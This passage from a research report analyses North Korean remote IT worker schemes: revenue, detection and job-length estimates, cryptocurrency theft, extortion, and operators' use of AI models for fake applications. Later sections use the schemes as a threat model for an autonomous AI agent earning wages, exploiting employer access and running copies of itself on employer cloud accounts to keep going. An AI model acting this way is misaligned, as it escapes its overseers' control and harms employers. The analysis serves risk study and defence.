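The revenue estimate may also include money that isn't wages. 38 North calls the MSMT's report one of the most detailed accounts of the schemes and praises its case studies. But 38 North's main criticism is that the report treats the workers as part of North Korea's hacking programme, which blurs the difference between people who earn wages and people who steal. The report also describes many separate ways of moving money without showing how they connect, 38 North says, which makes the revenue total very hard to check.

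Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, a collaborator in Vietnam converted more than $2 million into cryptocurrency for Amnokgang, a North Korean company that manages IT workers. Those workers had directly generated only about 15 per cent of the money, so counting all of it as IT wages would overstate the wages almost sevenfold. The Record's *US sanctions North Korea IT worker networks in Laos, Vietnam* gives a Treasury figure of about $2.5 million for the Vietnamese firm's conversions.

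TRM Labs' *US Treasury Sanctions DPRK Bankers and Front Companies Laundering Proceeds from Cybercrime* identifies $12.7 million that reached one North Korean bank's cryptocurrency wallets between June 2023 and May 2025. The firm infers that the payments are probably IT workers' income, since they arrived in a pattern resembling salaries. This may well be right, but the pattern is weaker evidence than knowing who paid and for what.

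Theft by the workers themselves probably can't fill the gap either. The largest 2024 theft that the MSMT and 38 North link to them was of $62.5 million in cryptocurrency from Munchables, an online game. The thieves struggled to launder the money, and the game's developers got it back.

The MSMT's 2026 report estimates that all North Korean workers abroad, between 35,600 and 101,280 people, brought the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. *N. Korea's overseas workers generate up to $800m a year* (Jung, 2026) lists information technology among the sectors covered. If IT workers alone earned $800 million, they would account for all of even the highest estimate, leaving nothing for tens of thousands of builders, factory workers and waitresses.

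The other workers' share is possible to estimate roughly:

- The 15,000 to 30,000 labourers in Russia, at $7,500 each, account for $113 million to $225 million.
- Pay in Russia may be up to five times what it is in China, so the 20,000 to 70,000 labourers in China add at least $30 million to $105 million.
- Subtracting low from low and high from high leaves about $310 million to $470 million for everyone else, including the IT workers abroad.
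- IT workers inside North Korea fall outside a total for overseas labour. At $120,000 each they would add $54 million to $144 million.

That makes at most about $360 million to $610 million for IT work, if 2025 was similar to 2024. $800 million is still just possible if every figure is at its most favourable extreme. The calculation is crude, and some of its inputs come from the same governments that produced the estimate it is checking, but it makes the lower half of the official range look more believable than the Treasury's figure. Earning $360 million to $610 million would take 3,000 to 5,000 workers at $120,000 each, so the simplest explanation is probably that the MSMT's head count is too low and that revenue was well short of $800 million.

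### What individual teams earned

The reported average of $120,000 a year may be too high, because the teams whose accounts investigators have seen mostly earned less. The best-documented team was in Laos and belonged to a trading office of North Korea's Second Academy of Natural Sciences, a weapons research body. The monitoring team estimates that the Laos team earned over $2.5 million between mid-2019 and mid-2024. It names 19 people associated with the Laos team in mid-2024 and 21 who left Laos for China later that year. If the team had about 20 members throughout, they averaged roughly $25,000 each a year.

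The team earned more towards the end. It probably made over $1.2 million in the 16 months from March 2023 to June 2024, almost half the five-year total. Monthly income ranged from nearly $40,000 to just over $100,000. Even the best month came to only about $5,000 a person, half the supposed minimum quota. Either the quota was unrealistic for this team, or its members had income that investigators didn't see. Some unseen income is quite likely, because one member, Choe Kum Song, held at least three American jobs at once.

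The Mangyongdae workers in China started out much closer to the quota. They earned about $1.5 million in 2022, $1 million in 2023 and $350,000 in the first half of 2024 from the jobs the MSMT lists. Averaged over the 13 named workers, their earnings fell from about $115,000 each in 2022 to a yearly rate of about $54,000 in 2024. The drop could be due to stricter platforms, fewer workers or gaps in the evidence.

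| Group | Period | People | Earnings | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All IT workers, official estimates | 2024 | 1,450 to 3,200 | $350 million to $800 million | $109,000 to $552,000 |
| Mangyongdae workers, China | 2022 | 13 | $1.5 million | $115,000 |
| Mangyongdae workers, China | 2023 | 13 | $1 million | $77,000 |
| Mangyongdae workers, China | First half of 2024 | 13 | $350,000 | $54,000 |
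| Laos team | Mid-2019 to mid-2024 | 19 to 21 | Over $2.5 million | $24,000 to $26,000 |
| Laos team | March 2023 to June 2024 | 19 to 21 | Over $1.2 million | $43,000 to $47,000 |

Some work pays even less. In early 2025 a Russian company contracted for 25 IT workers at an average salary of at least $1,200 a month, or $14,400 a year, with $4 an hour for overtime. In Dandong, teams of four build gambling websites for about $5,000 each, then charge $2,000 to $5,000 a month to maintain each one. A team would need at least eight sites at the top rate to meet its four members' quotas from maintenance fees alone.

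The record of these teams suggests that an ordinary North Korean IT worker earns roughly $25,000 to $115,000 a year for the government in Pyongyang, with a lot of variation. That is a respectable income for a freelancer, but far below $250,000. Before a UN session in January 2026, Jonathan Fritz of the US State Department told reporters about remote jobs with salaries in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a few workers surely have them.

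### What a court case can and can't tell us

The best-known figure in the court records is the $17.1 million that workers earned with Christina Chapman's help. That money came from 309 US companies, an average of about $55,000 each. Kejia Wang's group earned over $5 million from more than 100 companies, or about $50,000 each. The two averages are similar, though that may be partly chance.

Both figures are amounts per employer, not salaries. A company that employed a worker for a month counts the same as one that employed a worker for two years, or one that hired somebody and never paid. In the case against Jin and Prince, the ten companies with listed payments paid an average of about $87,000, but dividing the same total by all 64 companies gives less than $14,000.

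Chapman's scheme brought in about $5.7 million a year, so North Korea would need between 61 and 140 schemes of that size running at once to earn the official total. The Wall Street Journal estimated that there were several dozen American laptop farms, few of which were probably as large as hers. That doesn't rule out the official range, because laptop farms mainly serve American employers and much of the freelance work doesn't need one.

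A deeper problem is that the known cases are unusual. Prosecutors mostly charge people they can reach, so the cases overrepresent facilitators living in the United States, and larger laptop farms probably attract more attention. The known cases also exclude placements that nobody has noticed, which may include the longest and best-paid ones.

Companies have little reason to disclose that they hired a North Korean. According to CSIS, those that do risk damaging their reputation and losing customers, and may also face lawsuits or lose contracts. The financial losses can be substantial even before any publicity. *From Laptops to Laundromats*, by the security firm DomainTools, cites direct company losses of at least $3 million in Kejia Wang's case.

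A rise in the number of cases may not mean there are more workers. Reddy (2026) reports in *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms* that in October 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against 14 people and the seizure of 187 devices. That could mean the schemes were growing, or that investigators were getting better at finding them. The cases are good evidence of how much a group can earn, but poor evidence of the average.

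### Wages and stolen cryptocurrency

North Korea's hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024, 1.5 to 3.5 times the estimated revenue from IT work. The monitoring team counted only thefts it could attribute to North Korea with high confidence, so the real total may be higher. In 2025 the total passed $2 billion, according to a US State Department statement quoted in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

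Theft is much less regular, though. One attack, on the exchange Bybit in February 2025, yielded $1.4 billion of the $1.65 billion that North Korea stole in the first nine months of that year. The other thefts totaled about $250 million, slightly less than nine months of IT work would bring in at the lowest official estimate.

The sums also measure different things. Stolen cryptocurrency has to pass through launderers and brokers before North Korea can spend most of it, and the Bybit theft was so large that the hackers had to bring in more brokers in Russia and elsewhere. They had probably cashed out all of it by September 2025, but the brokers would have expected a fee. Salaries are easier to move because they reach the facilitator's account as ordinary income, although payment companies block some of them.

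Online theft is more lucrative for North Korea than remote IT work, but it still keeps thousands of people in these jobs. One plausible reason is that the jobs provide steady income. Another is that a programmer who can build a payment page for $35 an hour may not be able to rob an exchange successfully. The Munchables thieves, for example, failed to get away with the money.

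## How often are they detected, and how long do they last?

Nobody knows what share of North Korean IT workers get caught. Security companies publish plenty of figures, but they count the workers somebody noticed, and a rate also needs the ones nobody noticed. "Detection rate" can also mean several different things, and each needs its own missing number:

- The share of false applications that employers stop. This needs the total number of applications North Koreans send.
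- The share of hires that employers later find out about. This needs the total number of hires.
- The monthly exit rate, which is the chance that a worker in a given job loses or leaves it in a given month, for any reason. This needs start and end dates for a fair sample of jobs.
- The time until prosecutors charge a facilitator. This needs the facilitators they have never charged.
- The share of the money that authorities recover. This needs the workers' total earnings.

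The exit rate matters most to anyone who has to live on the income, because the pay stops when the job ends for any reason.

### Applications that employers stop

Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, wrote on LinkedIn that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean operatives from joining since April 2024, or about 90 a month. Newser's *Amazon* (2025) dates the post to 19 December 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Over 1,800 North Korean applicants flood Amazon*, an AI model looks for links to nearly 200 high-risk institutions, anomalies across applications and locations that don't fit together, and people review what it finds. Schmidt put the growth in applications from suspected operatives at 27 per cent a quarter, which would multiply them by about 2.6 in a year, although The Independent describes the growth as nearly a third over the past year.

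Amazon doesn't depend on selling hiring checks, so it has less reason than a security vendor to cause alarm. But its count of 1,800 doesn't show what share of operatives the screening stopped. That share would be 90 per cent if another 200 got through and half if another 1,800 did. Some of the people Amazon stopped may also have been honest applicants with odd paperwork.

One widely repeated figure comes from Pindrop, which sells software for detecting fake voices and video. Its chief executive, Vijay Balasubramaniyan, told Fortune (2025), "We're finding one in 343 applicants is from North Korea," referring to applicants for Pindrop's own fully remote jobs. His wording is stronger than the evidence, because Pindrop elsewhere describes these applicants only as linked to infrastructure or behaviour associated with North Korea.

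Fortune reported in April 2025 that Pindrop had begun looking into its own applicants by advertising for a senior back-end developer and scanning the candidates with its product. It received 827 applications. At a rate of one in 343, that many applications would include two or three from North Koreans, so a single extra suspect would change the rate considerably. Pindrop's *Inside the DPRK Threat* later put the rate at one in 47, a sevenfold rise within a year. More North Koreans may have applied, or Pindrop may have become better at spotting them or quicker to suspect people.

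Pindrop considered 16.8 per cent of its applicants fake, nearly 60 for each one it linked to North Korea. Most of the fraud a careful employer catches is therefore of some other kind.

The largest set of interviews comes from Okta, which sells software for managing logins and verifying identities. *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (Conant and Tilley, 2025) linked more than 130 identities to over 6,500 initial job interviews at more than 5,000 companies. The interviews took place over the four years to mid-2025, according to CyberScoop. A later Okta post gives the number of companies as 500, which is almost certainly an error. Okta combined its own data with outside sources and withheld the details to avoid warning the workers. It says the 130 identities are a small sample, probably skewed towards American employers.

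At most 10 per cent of these candidates reached a follow-up interview, though Conant and Tilley are less confident in this estimate. Employers didn't necessarily detect the rest, because interviewers also turn down most honest candidates, and a recruiter may reject someone for poor English without suspecting fraud. Okta's sample also leaves out every application that failed to get an interview.

The workers' own records show that a rejection does them little harm. Flare and IBM X-Force's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* (2026) draws on timesheets, task lists and translation histories from computers that the workers probably used. A freelancer might bid on 80 to 1,000 projects in a month and win about ten, each paying $200 to $1,000 on average. Clients therefore turned down 88 to 99 per cent of bids, but the worker could still bring in $2,000 to $10,000 a month. People seeking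 full-time jobs sent 30 to more than 120 applications a day. At that volume, if an employer stops nine out of ten false applications, the main effect is that the team has to send more.

### Hires that employers find out about

CrowdStrike's *2025 Threat Hunting Report* (2025) has the best-known count of actual hires. Between July 2024 and June 2025, the security company investigated more than 320 incidents in which North Koreans had obtained jobs as remote software developers. Its analysts find such cases by searching data from the computers and accounts of its thousands of customers.

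Elsewhere in the same document, CrowdStrike describes the 320 incidents as 320 companies, up 220 per cent on the year before. The two counts match only if no company had more than one incident. The increase implies about 100 cases in the previous year, and it could reflect more North Korean workers being hired, more CrowdStrike customers or a more determined search. CrowdStrike (2025) put the company count in the subheading of its press release, which was issued during a large security conference and invited readers to start a free trial. Vendors like CrowdStrike, Okta and Pindrop have some of the best data on the workers, but they also earn more when employers are worried.

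Newer figures can't be used to extend the series. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) found that activity by the group it calls Famous Chollima doubled in 2025, but that name covers hackers who break into cryptocurrency companies as well as the IT workers. Its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) added automated attacks to its intrusion counts, so the totals are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

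If North Korea earned $350 million to $800 million in a year, at the $55,000 per employer seen in Christina Chapman's case, its workers would have needed roughly 6,400 to 14,500 new employers that year. CrowdStrike's 320 would be between 2 and 5 per cent of them. That share isn't a detection rate, because CrowdStrike sees only its own customers and other employers make their own discoveries. Small freelance jobs would raise the number of clients. Still, the calculation suggests that one of the largest published counts covers only a small part of the hiring.

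The closest thing to an audit comes from investigator Michael Barnhart, who found North Korean workers at 18 of 20 mid-size companies he sampled, according to Pindrop. If he had picked the 20 at random, the true share of mid-size companies with a North Korean worker would probably be between 68 and 99 per cent.

The 20 companies were probably not typical. CrowdStrike thinks each worker probably holds three or four jobs at once. At four jobs each, even the UN panel's highest estimate of 10,000 workers abroad would fill only 40,000 jobs, far fewer than the number of mid-size companies in the United States alone. Barnhart may have looked at companies that had reason to worry, or at companies in industries that hire many remote developers. If so, his result is alarming for those companies but can't be applied to the rest.

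Employers rarely describe their own cases, but KnowBe4 did in July 2024. It had hired a software engineer whose interviews and background check raised no alarm. The laptop KnowBe4 sent out began loading malware almost as soon as it arrived, and the security team noticed. The team would have had much less to notice if the worker had started on the assigned tasks instead.

### Getting fired without getting caught

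Workers often lose their jobs because they do them badly. In the typical case that Flare and IBM X-Force describe, colleagues start to ask about the quality of the work after weeks or months. A manager has to walk the new developer through a basic task, and human resources may send a performance improvement plan. Eventually the company fires the worker and asks for the laptop back.

One employer told a worker it had just fired that it would send the last paycheck once it received the laptop. It would hardly have promised that if it had known it was dealing with a sanctioned country, so this worker was fired without being found out. Any statistic that treated a lost job as a detection would wrongly include this case.

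The workers seem to have believed that many of the employers who fired them had not discovered their false identities. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports that fired workers used to offer the company references for their other false identities, hoping to be hired again. That would make sense only if they thought the employer still believed in the first identity. Since late October 2024, more of them have threatened to release company data instead, possibly because they now suspect that their employers know who they are. If so, discovery accounts for more of the dismissals than before.

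The monitoring team also gives several job lengths for a single delegation. Chonsurim, a front company for North Korea's defence ministry, has directed a group of at least eight workers in Laos, and their jobs varied enormously:

| Client or employer | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| US cryptocurrency finance company | From October 2021 | Ended soon after it began |
| US start-up developing a digital collectible | July to December 2022 | About 6 months, several workers |
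| European manufacturer | August 2022 to July 2023 | About 11 months |
| US customer-management software company | From March 2024 | 8 months |
| Another US customer-management software company | Up to November 2024 | 8 years, several workers |

The first job ended because the developer, Choe Song Won, missed project milestones. By August 2022 he was working for another American company in the same business. The monitoring team does not say why the other jobs ended, and a freelance contract can end because the work is finished.

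More than one person probably worked the eight-year job. The monitoring team refers to "developers" in the plural, and the delegation rotated its members, with experienced workers training newcomers before they left. The client apparently kept getting acceptable work, so the people doing it could change without giving the client a reason to look for someone new.

### Estimating the monthly exit rate

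Nobody has published start and end dates for a large sample of these jobs, but earnings per employer allow a rough estimate. Suppose a job pays $w$ dollars a month and each employer pays $E$ dollars in total before the job ends. The average job then lasts $E/w$ months. If the chance of losing it is the same every month, that chance is one divided by the average length:

$$h = \frac{1}{E/w} = \frac{w}{E}$$

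If jobs pay $8,000 a month, the $55,000 per employer in Chapman's case implies that the average job lasts 6.9 months and that about 15 per cent of jobs end each month. At that rate, half of the jobs would end within four to five months, and about 15 per cent would last a year. A worker would need to find a new job about every three and a half months to keep two going.

This requires several assumptions. Each company employs one worker at a time, the worker gets full pay from the first month to the last, and Chapman's 309 companies resemble other employers. The $8,000 is itself a guess, equivalent to a salary of $96,000 a year, compared with the $120,000 that Jin Sung-Il expected. The result changes quite a lot with the inputs:

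| Assumption | Earnings per employer | Average length | Monthly exit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 a month, all of Chapman's companies | $55,000 | 6.9 months | 15% |
| $10,000 a month, all of Chapman's companies | $55,000 | 5.5 months | 18% |
| $5,000 a month, all of Chapman's companies | $55,000 | 11 months | 9% |
| $8,000 a month, if a third of Chapman's companies never paid | $83,000 | 10.4 months | 10% |
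| $8,000 a month, the ten companies with listed payments in Jin's case | $87,000 | 10.8 months | 9% |
| $8,000 a month, all 64 companies in Jin's case | $14,000 | 1.7 months | 59% |

Including hires that never paid anything lowers the average earnings and makes the exit rate look higher, as the last two rows show. An estimate of what a new hire is worth should include them, because winning a job that never pays still takes work. They are better left out when estimating how long a paying job lasts, but the records in Jin's case don't show which hires they were.

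Police raids also raise the estimate by ending jobs that might have continued for months, as the FBI's search of Chapman's house did in October 2023. At $8,000 a month, $17.1 million pays for about 2,140 months of work, during which 309 jobs ended. If each of the roughly 90 laptops that agents seized was in use for a current job, the search ended about 90 jobs and ordinary causes ended the other 219 or so, which gives a monthly exit rate of about 10 per cent without the raid. Some of the laptops had probably been idle, so on these assumptions the rate would be between 10 and 15 per cent.

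That doesn't make the raid irrelevant to a worker's income. It's a separate risk, and one that ends many jobs on the same day.

The weakest assumption is probably that the exit rate stays constant. At 15 per cent a month, fewer than one job in three million would last eight years, yet the monitoring team found one that did, in a delegation with perhaps a few dozen jobs. Exit rates must differ a lot between jobs. Workers who can't do the job probably lose it quickly, while those who get through the first few months are then much less likely to lose theirs. If so, the typical job lasts less than seven months and a few long ones bring in much of the money.

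There is no comparable figure here for honest remote contractors, many of whom also leave after a few months, so we can't tell how much of the 15 per cent comes from the deception. It could be a small part. The estimate is consistent with Okta's conclusion that even jobs lasting a few weeks or months can be worthwhile for North Korea if it runs enough of them.

### How long facilitators last, and how much money comes back

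Facilitators often operate for longer than the jobs they support last. Chapman had been working for three years, about five times the estimated length of an average job, when the FBI searched her house. Prosecutors announced the charges seven months later. Matthew Knoot had been working for 13 months when the FBI searched his home, and prosecutors charged him about a year later, in August 2024. Erick Prince began in June 2020, four and a half years before his indictment.

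These times cover only people whom prosecutors eventually charged, which leaves out anyone who hosted laptops for a year and stopped without being charged, and anyone still doing it. People who started recently are in the sample only if investigators caught them quickly, so an average across the charged cases would make law enforcement look faster than it is. To correct for this, researchers would need to know how many people are hosting laptops now and when they started. The estimate of several dozen American laptop farms doesn't include start dates.

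Investigators can also know about workers but be unable to stop them. In 2024 a member of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team told the Chinese government about four delegations operating in China. China has not indicated that it took any action.

Authorities seem to recover very little of the money. The wages Chapman had to forfeit were 1.7 per cent of the $17.1 million, or 2.7 per cent with the judgment for her own fees, if she can pay it. Oleksandr Didenko forfeited more, but prosecutors have given only a vague total for his customers' earnings, so the percentage recovered is unclear.

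Payment companies may stop more money than the courts do, though no one has published a total. Amnokgang, the company that manages IT workers in Russia, had many blocked payments and suspended accounts. In mid-2024 a collaborator in Vietnam opened a bank account for it in the United States, with an Argentine listed as the beneficiary. A blocked payment can therefore be lost, or only delayed until someone opens another account.

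### Counting the workers nobody has noticed

Every dataset described here includes only workers who were exposed in some way. Amazon's screening model flagged applicants, CrowdStrike's analysts recognised something workers did on a company computer, and Flare and IBM X-Force could study only people whose records had leaked. A worker who borrows a real American's identity, does decent work and leaves on good terms may never appear in any of these datasets.

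The datasets therefore probably contain too many careless workers, whose jobs tend to be shorter. There's also a bias toward longer jobs, because a job that lasts for years gives an employer more chances to notice something. It isn't obvious which bias is larger.

One way to estimate a hidden population is to compare two lists of its members. Ecologists do this with animals that they tag and release. If the first list has $n_1$ names, the second has $n_2$ and $m$ names appear on both, the total is roughly:

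$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one security company knows of 130 false identities, another knows of 100, and ten are on both lists. The second company has found one in 13 of the identities on the first list. If it has found the same proportion of all false identities, the total is 13 times its 100, or 1,300.

The method works only if the companies compile their lists independently, but they don't. Okta briefs others in the industry on its findings. Group-IB, another security company, began its search with an email address that the software company GitLab had already exposed. That address led to an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The account had advertised an Argentine developer in October 2023 and a Texan one seven months later, and it was still active in March 2026.

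Group-IB found that GitLab's list was incomplete, but we can't tell by how much, because Group-IB searched by following links from that list. Shared leads make the two lists overlap more than independent searches would, so an estimate of the total based on that overlap would be too low. Name changes hide some of the overlap and push the estimate up. Even an accurate estimate would count identities rather than workers, and one worker can have a dozen identities.

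A researcher could set up a decoy by posing as a facilitator, lending a worker a computer and recording what happens on it. This would show how the worker spends the day, how many jobs he has and how much help he gets from AI. But measuring how long an employer takes to notice would require a real employer, and somebody would have to decide whether to warn it.

The most direct method would be an audit in which researchers choose remote employees at random from many companies' payrolls and have someone check each of them in person. If one in 500 were a North Korean using a false identity, an audit of 5,000 people would find about ten, though chance could easily produce anything from five to 18. The researchers could then ask the employers how many of these workers they had already suspected and how long each had worked there. That would provide the first real estimate of the share of these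 hires that employers find out about.

An audit like this would be expensive, and companies have little reason to volunteer. A company that found a North Korean worker it might otherwise never have noticed would have to stop paying him, investigate what he had seen and consider whether it had broken sanctions law.

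## What access do the jobs give beyond a salary?

A North Korean IT worker can usually see a lot of his employer's internal information. A developer needs the company's source code to do the job, and in the first week he normally also gets an email account and access to the team's chat channels and shared documents. Depending on the role, he may also be able to open customer records or the cloud accounts the company uses to run its product.

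Most of a company's defences are meant to keep strangers out. An outside hacker has to steal a password or find a security flaw to get in, but the company gives a new developer a password. It can still limit what each employee can open and keep records of what they do. But copying code to a laptop looks the same whether the developer means to work on it or steal it. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team advises companies to avoid giving remote IT workers access to proprietary information, but this is difficult when they are hired to write proprietary code.

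### Cryptocurrency theft by hired developers

Some kinds of access come only with time. In an indictment the Justice Department announced in June 2025, prosecutors allege that a cryptocurrency technology company in Atlanta hired Kim Kwang Jin, a North Korean using a stolen identity, in about December 2020. A Serbian cryptocurrency company hired his teammate Jong Pong Ju, under the name "Bryan Cho", in May 2021. Once the companies trusted the two men, they assigned them projects involving the companies' own cryptocurrency. Prosecutors say Jong took about $175,000 in February 2022, nine months after he started, and Kim took about $740,000 a month later, after 15 months in the job. Both were still at large when the charges were announced, so no court had tested the allegations.

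Jong and Kim would probably have earned much less by keeping their jobs. If a typical job brings in about $55,000 before it ends, as in Christina Chapman's case, Jong stole what three jobs would have paid and Kim what 13 would have. On that estimate, any worker with access to more than $55,000 of an employer's money has a financial reason to steal it, provided he can keep it. Few workers seem to steal, probably because most jobs don't involve handling money, and because a theft ends the job and may lead investigators to the rest of the team.

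Keeping stolen money can also be hard. In March 2024, thieves who included a developer working on the game Munchables stole $62.5 million from it. They cashed out only $6,220 and returned the money the next day. Moving large sums off the game's network was slow, and the thieves had apparently not planned for that.

The monitoring team lists 40 cryptocurrency thefts by North Koreans between January 2024 and September 2025, and blames IT workers for ten of them. Those ten add up to about $23.4 million, less than 1 per cent of the total stolen. The largest was just under $6 million, and six were below $2 million. Nine of the ten took place in 2024 and brought in about $22.7 million. IT workers' wages that year came to at least 15 times as much, by the lowest official estimate. The list doesn't show which of the thieves worked for the companies they stole from.

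The $23.4 million could be too low. In its list, the monitoring team attributes the $55 million theft from the exchange BTCTurk to a hacking group, but elsewhere it cites a private company that attributes the theft to IT workers. Munchables isn't on the list, presumably because the thieves gave the money back. Adding every disputed or returned theft brings the total to about $142 million. CSIS writes that IT workers have stolen "hundreds of millions of dollars" from cryptocurrency companies. That figure would have to include earlier thefts or some that the monitoring team attributes to hackers.

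### Extortion and stolen data

A fired worker loses his salary but keeps whatever data he copied. Extortion by fired workers has risen since late October 2024, and Mandiant data that the monitoring team published show that they have targeted larger organisations too. Some threatened to give source code or other internal data to a competitor. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* warned American businesses about the practice in January 2025. Anvilogic's *North Korean IT Workers Leveraging Insider Access for Extortion* (2025) quotes the FBI as saying that workers demanded ransoms after companies discovered them.

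Announcing sanctions on 28 October 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that North Korea's IT operatives "weaponize sensitive data and extort businesses for substantial payments" (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). He had used the same words in a U.S. Department of the Treasury announcement in March, so the October statement is not evidence of a further rise in extortion. The sums Greig reports from the October sanctions are for wages and laundering, such as the $750,000 or more that six workers had earned since 2025. Without a count of attempts or a total for ransoms paid, we can't tell whether extortion is a substantial source of income or an occasional last resort.

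The most sensitive documented theft was from a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Between 19 January and 2 April 2024, someone abroad working with Kejia Wang's group accessed one of the contractor's laptops and its files without permission. The stolen data included technical information under US military export controls. The Justice Department has not said where the data went. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang received long prison sentences, but eight other people charged in the case were still at large in April 2026.

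Some workers look for sensitive jobs. In April and May 2024 Mandiant detected suspected North Koreans applying for one position that required a US security clearance and another at a government contractor. The applicants may have wanted secrets, though such jobs also tend to pay well.

In other cases, the evidence shows access but not theft. Workers from the Korea Mangyongdae Computer Technology Corporation got jobs with a regional hospital network in China in October and November 2023. The monitoring team considers this a risk to the network's medical systems and patient data, but reports no harm to either. China hosts most of North Korea's overseas IT workers, yet its institutions evidently can't always recognise them.

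Workers can also steal data without losing the job. Kyonghung, a North Korean company of 15 people in Dandong, builds and maintains gambling websites. Its workers took users' account information from the sites' databases and sold personal data to third parties. A company will notice if its cryptocurrency disappears, but copying data leaves the original in place, so Kyonghung's clients could easily have kept paying their monthly maintenance fees.

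### Influence over hiring and spending

A few workers gained authority as well as access. For example, the worker in Laos used a false identity and became a senior leader at an American start-up in 2022. He commissioned up to $250,000 of work, could subcontract to other North Koreans, and was effectively in charge of checking other people.

Even a junior developer can help colleagues get hired. According to the Justice Department, the Serbian company later hired a third member of Jong's team, "Peter Xiao", on Jong's recommendation. Employers often trust a referral from someone who already does good work, so this one probably made it easier for "Xiao" to get past the checks a stranger would face.

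Choe Kum Song, the worker in Laos who held at least three American jobs at once, also appears to have been a lead engineer at a Singaporean company that issued verifiable digital certificates. People use these to prove qualifications or other facts about themselves online. The monitoring team doesn't report that Choe misused the position, but it would be unusually useful to someone forging identities.

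### How common is misuse?

Most of the known workers seem to have wanted steady pay. Their managers set monthly quotas, which give workers a reason to keep their jobs, and the Chonsurim group kept one American client for eight years. The monitoring team lists ten thefts. If a different worker committed each one, the thieves would be fewer than 1 per cent of the estimated workforce, though several people may have taken part in each theft.

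Reports of data theft also don't claim that it is common. The Hacker News' *U.S. Treasury Sanctions DPRK IT-Worker Scheme* (2025) reports malware, data theft and extortion in "select cases". CBS News reported in March 2026 that, according to the authorities, workers had planted malware to steal information "in some cases". Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity Over North Korean IT Worker* (2026) lists the same kinds of misuse without saying how many workers were involved.

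The published cases probably understate data theft more than they understate extortion or cryptocurrency theft. An extortionist has to tell the employer what he has taken, and anyone can look up cryptocurrency transfers on a public ledger. But copying a file may leave only a log entry that nobody reads, and companies that do notice have good reasons to keep quiet. The cases are therefore fairly good evidence that few workers steal cryptocurrency, but much weaker evidence that few copy data.

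### Are the workers part of North Korea's hacking operation?

Researchers disagree about how closely the IT workers are tied to the state's hackers. The monitoring team treats them as parts of one programme and finds that they increasingly collaborate and share methods. CSIS sees an "increasingly blurred line" between the two. 38 North objects to treating them together and points out that the monitoring team never establishes whether the collaboration is systematic or improvised.

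There is good evidence that some North Korean organisations do both freelance IT work and hacking. The 722 Liaison Office does both, and it belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the intelligence agency that commands North Korea's most capable hackers. The director of Kyonghung has ties to the same agency. Teams under the Ministry of State Security also do both kinds of work. The Hacker News cites the security firm DTEX as saying that Chinyong, a company with offices in China, Laos and Russia, has deployed workers for both freelance jobs and cryptocurrency theft.

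Other links between IT workers and hackers are weaker. An animation studio in Dalian had contact with known hackers and used many of the same facilitators, but two groups can use the same facilitator without working together. In early 2024, Sin Chong Min, who managed IT workers from North Korea, was developing a cryptocurrency game meant to steal from its players. Around the same time, the hacking group Moonstone Sleet was promoting a malicious game with the same name. Sin had past ties to Chinyong's teams, but the monitoring team found no evidence of a direct link between Moonstone Sleet and Chinyong's workers.

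38 North argues that the Munchables theft shows the two groups have different skills. The people who robbed Munchables understood the game's software but couldn't launder the proceeds, whereas the hackers who robbed the exchange Bybit converted all of a far larger sum within about seven months. The inference is reasonable, but a single failed theft is weak evidence about thousands of workers. 38 North also accepts that some IT workers have stolen cryptocurrency, which undermines any strict division between workers and thieves.

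A few organisations probably mix the two, while most workers probably spend their days on paid development. That is little reassurance to an employer, because a worker who doesn't know how to exploit his access can pass it to someone who does. An AI agent working alone would have no such colleagues and would have to exploit the access itself.

### Money and access

An agent could spend its wages anywhere, on servers, software or a facilitator's fee, but it could use its access only at the employer that granted it. The employer can usually revoke that access within a day of deciding to. Wages from ten jobs also add up to a larger budget, while access to ten unrelated companies' code may be no more useful than access to one.

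The table compares how well each kind of gain survives the end of a job.

| What the worker gains | Does it outlast the job? | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Wages already spent or moved abroad | Yes | Hardly anyone |
| Wages in a payment account | Yes, unless someone blocks the account | Payment companies and courts |
| Stolen cryptocurrency | Yes, if the thief can launder it | Exchanges and currency issuers that freeze it |
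| Copied data | Yes, though it may become outdated | Hardly anyone |
| Use of the employer's systems | No, unless the worker has kept another way in | The employer |
| Influence over hiring | Partly, if colleagues keep their jobs | The employer, if it finds them |

An employer can revoke access quickly only if it knows everything the worker could reach. CSIS reports that some groups leave hidden ways back into a company's systems. The Munchables thieves evidently still had access about half an hour after the main theft, when they took another 73 ether (roughly $260,000 of cryptocurrency).

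Cloud accounts could be more useful to an AI agent than to a North Korean worker, because the agent needs computers to run on. An agent that could run a copy of itself on an employer's account would not first need to buy computing power with a salary. But the copy would add to the employer's bill, and it would stop when the employer closed the account. The agent would then need computers elsewhere to keep running, and probably money to pay for them.

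## How much of the workers' job is already done by AI?

AI models already write much of what North Korean IT workers send to employers, including applications, code and chat messages. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (2025), named after the company's term for the workers, traces this back to 2024. People still attend the meetings and decide what to do with the models' answers.

Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, makes the boldest claim about how the work is divided between the operators and AI. It investigated a large number of accounts linked to the schemes and concluded that the operators did not seem able to write code, fix bugs or communicate professionally without Claude. According to public reporting that Anthropic relied on, they were still keeping jobs at Fortune 500 companies. If so, Claude supplied much of the skill in those jobs, but this does not show whether it could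 have kept them without the operators.

### Applications

A fake applicant needs a plausible name and work history, and AI can produce both in minutes. According to Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026), the workers have asked models for lists of names that suit a given nationality. They also have models pull required skills from job postings, then shape an identity to match.

OpenAI's February case study, *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), describes operators who also used AI to invent people to act as references. They used it to write social media posts recruiting real people to host laptops or lend their identities, because the scheme still needed them. A June 2025 follow-up with the same title found operators trying to automate writing résumés from job descriptions and templates. OpenAI couldn't determine the operators' nationality in either case, but their behaviour matched published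 descriptions of the North Korean schemes.

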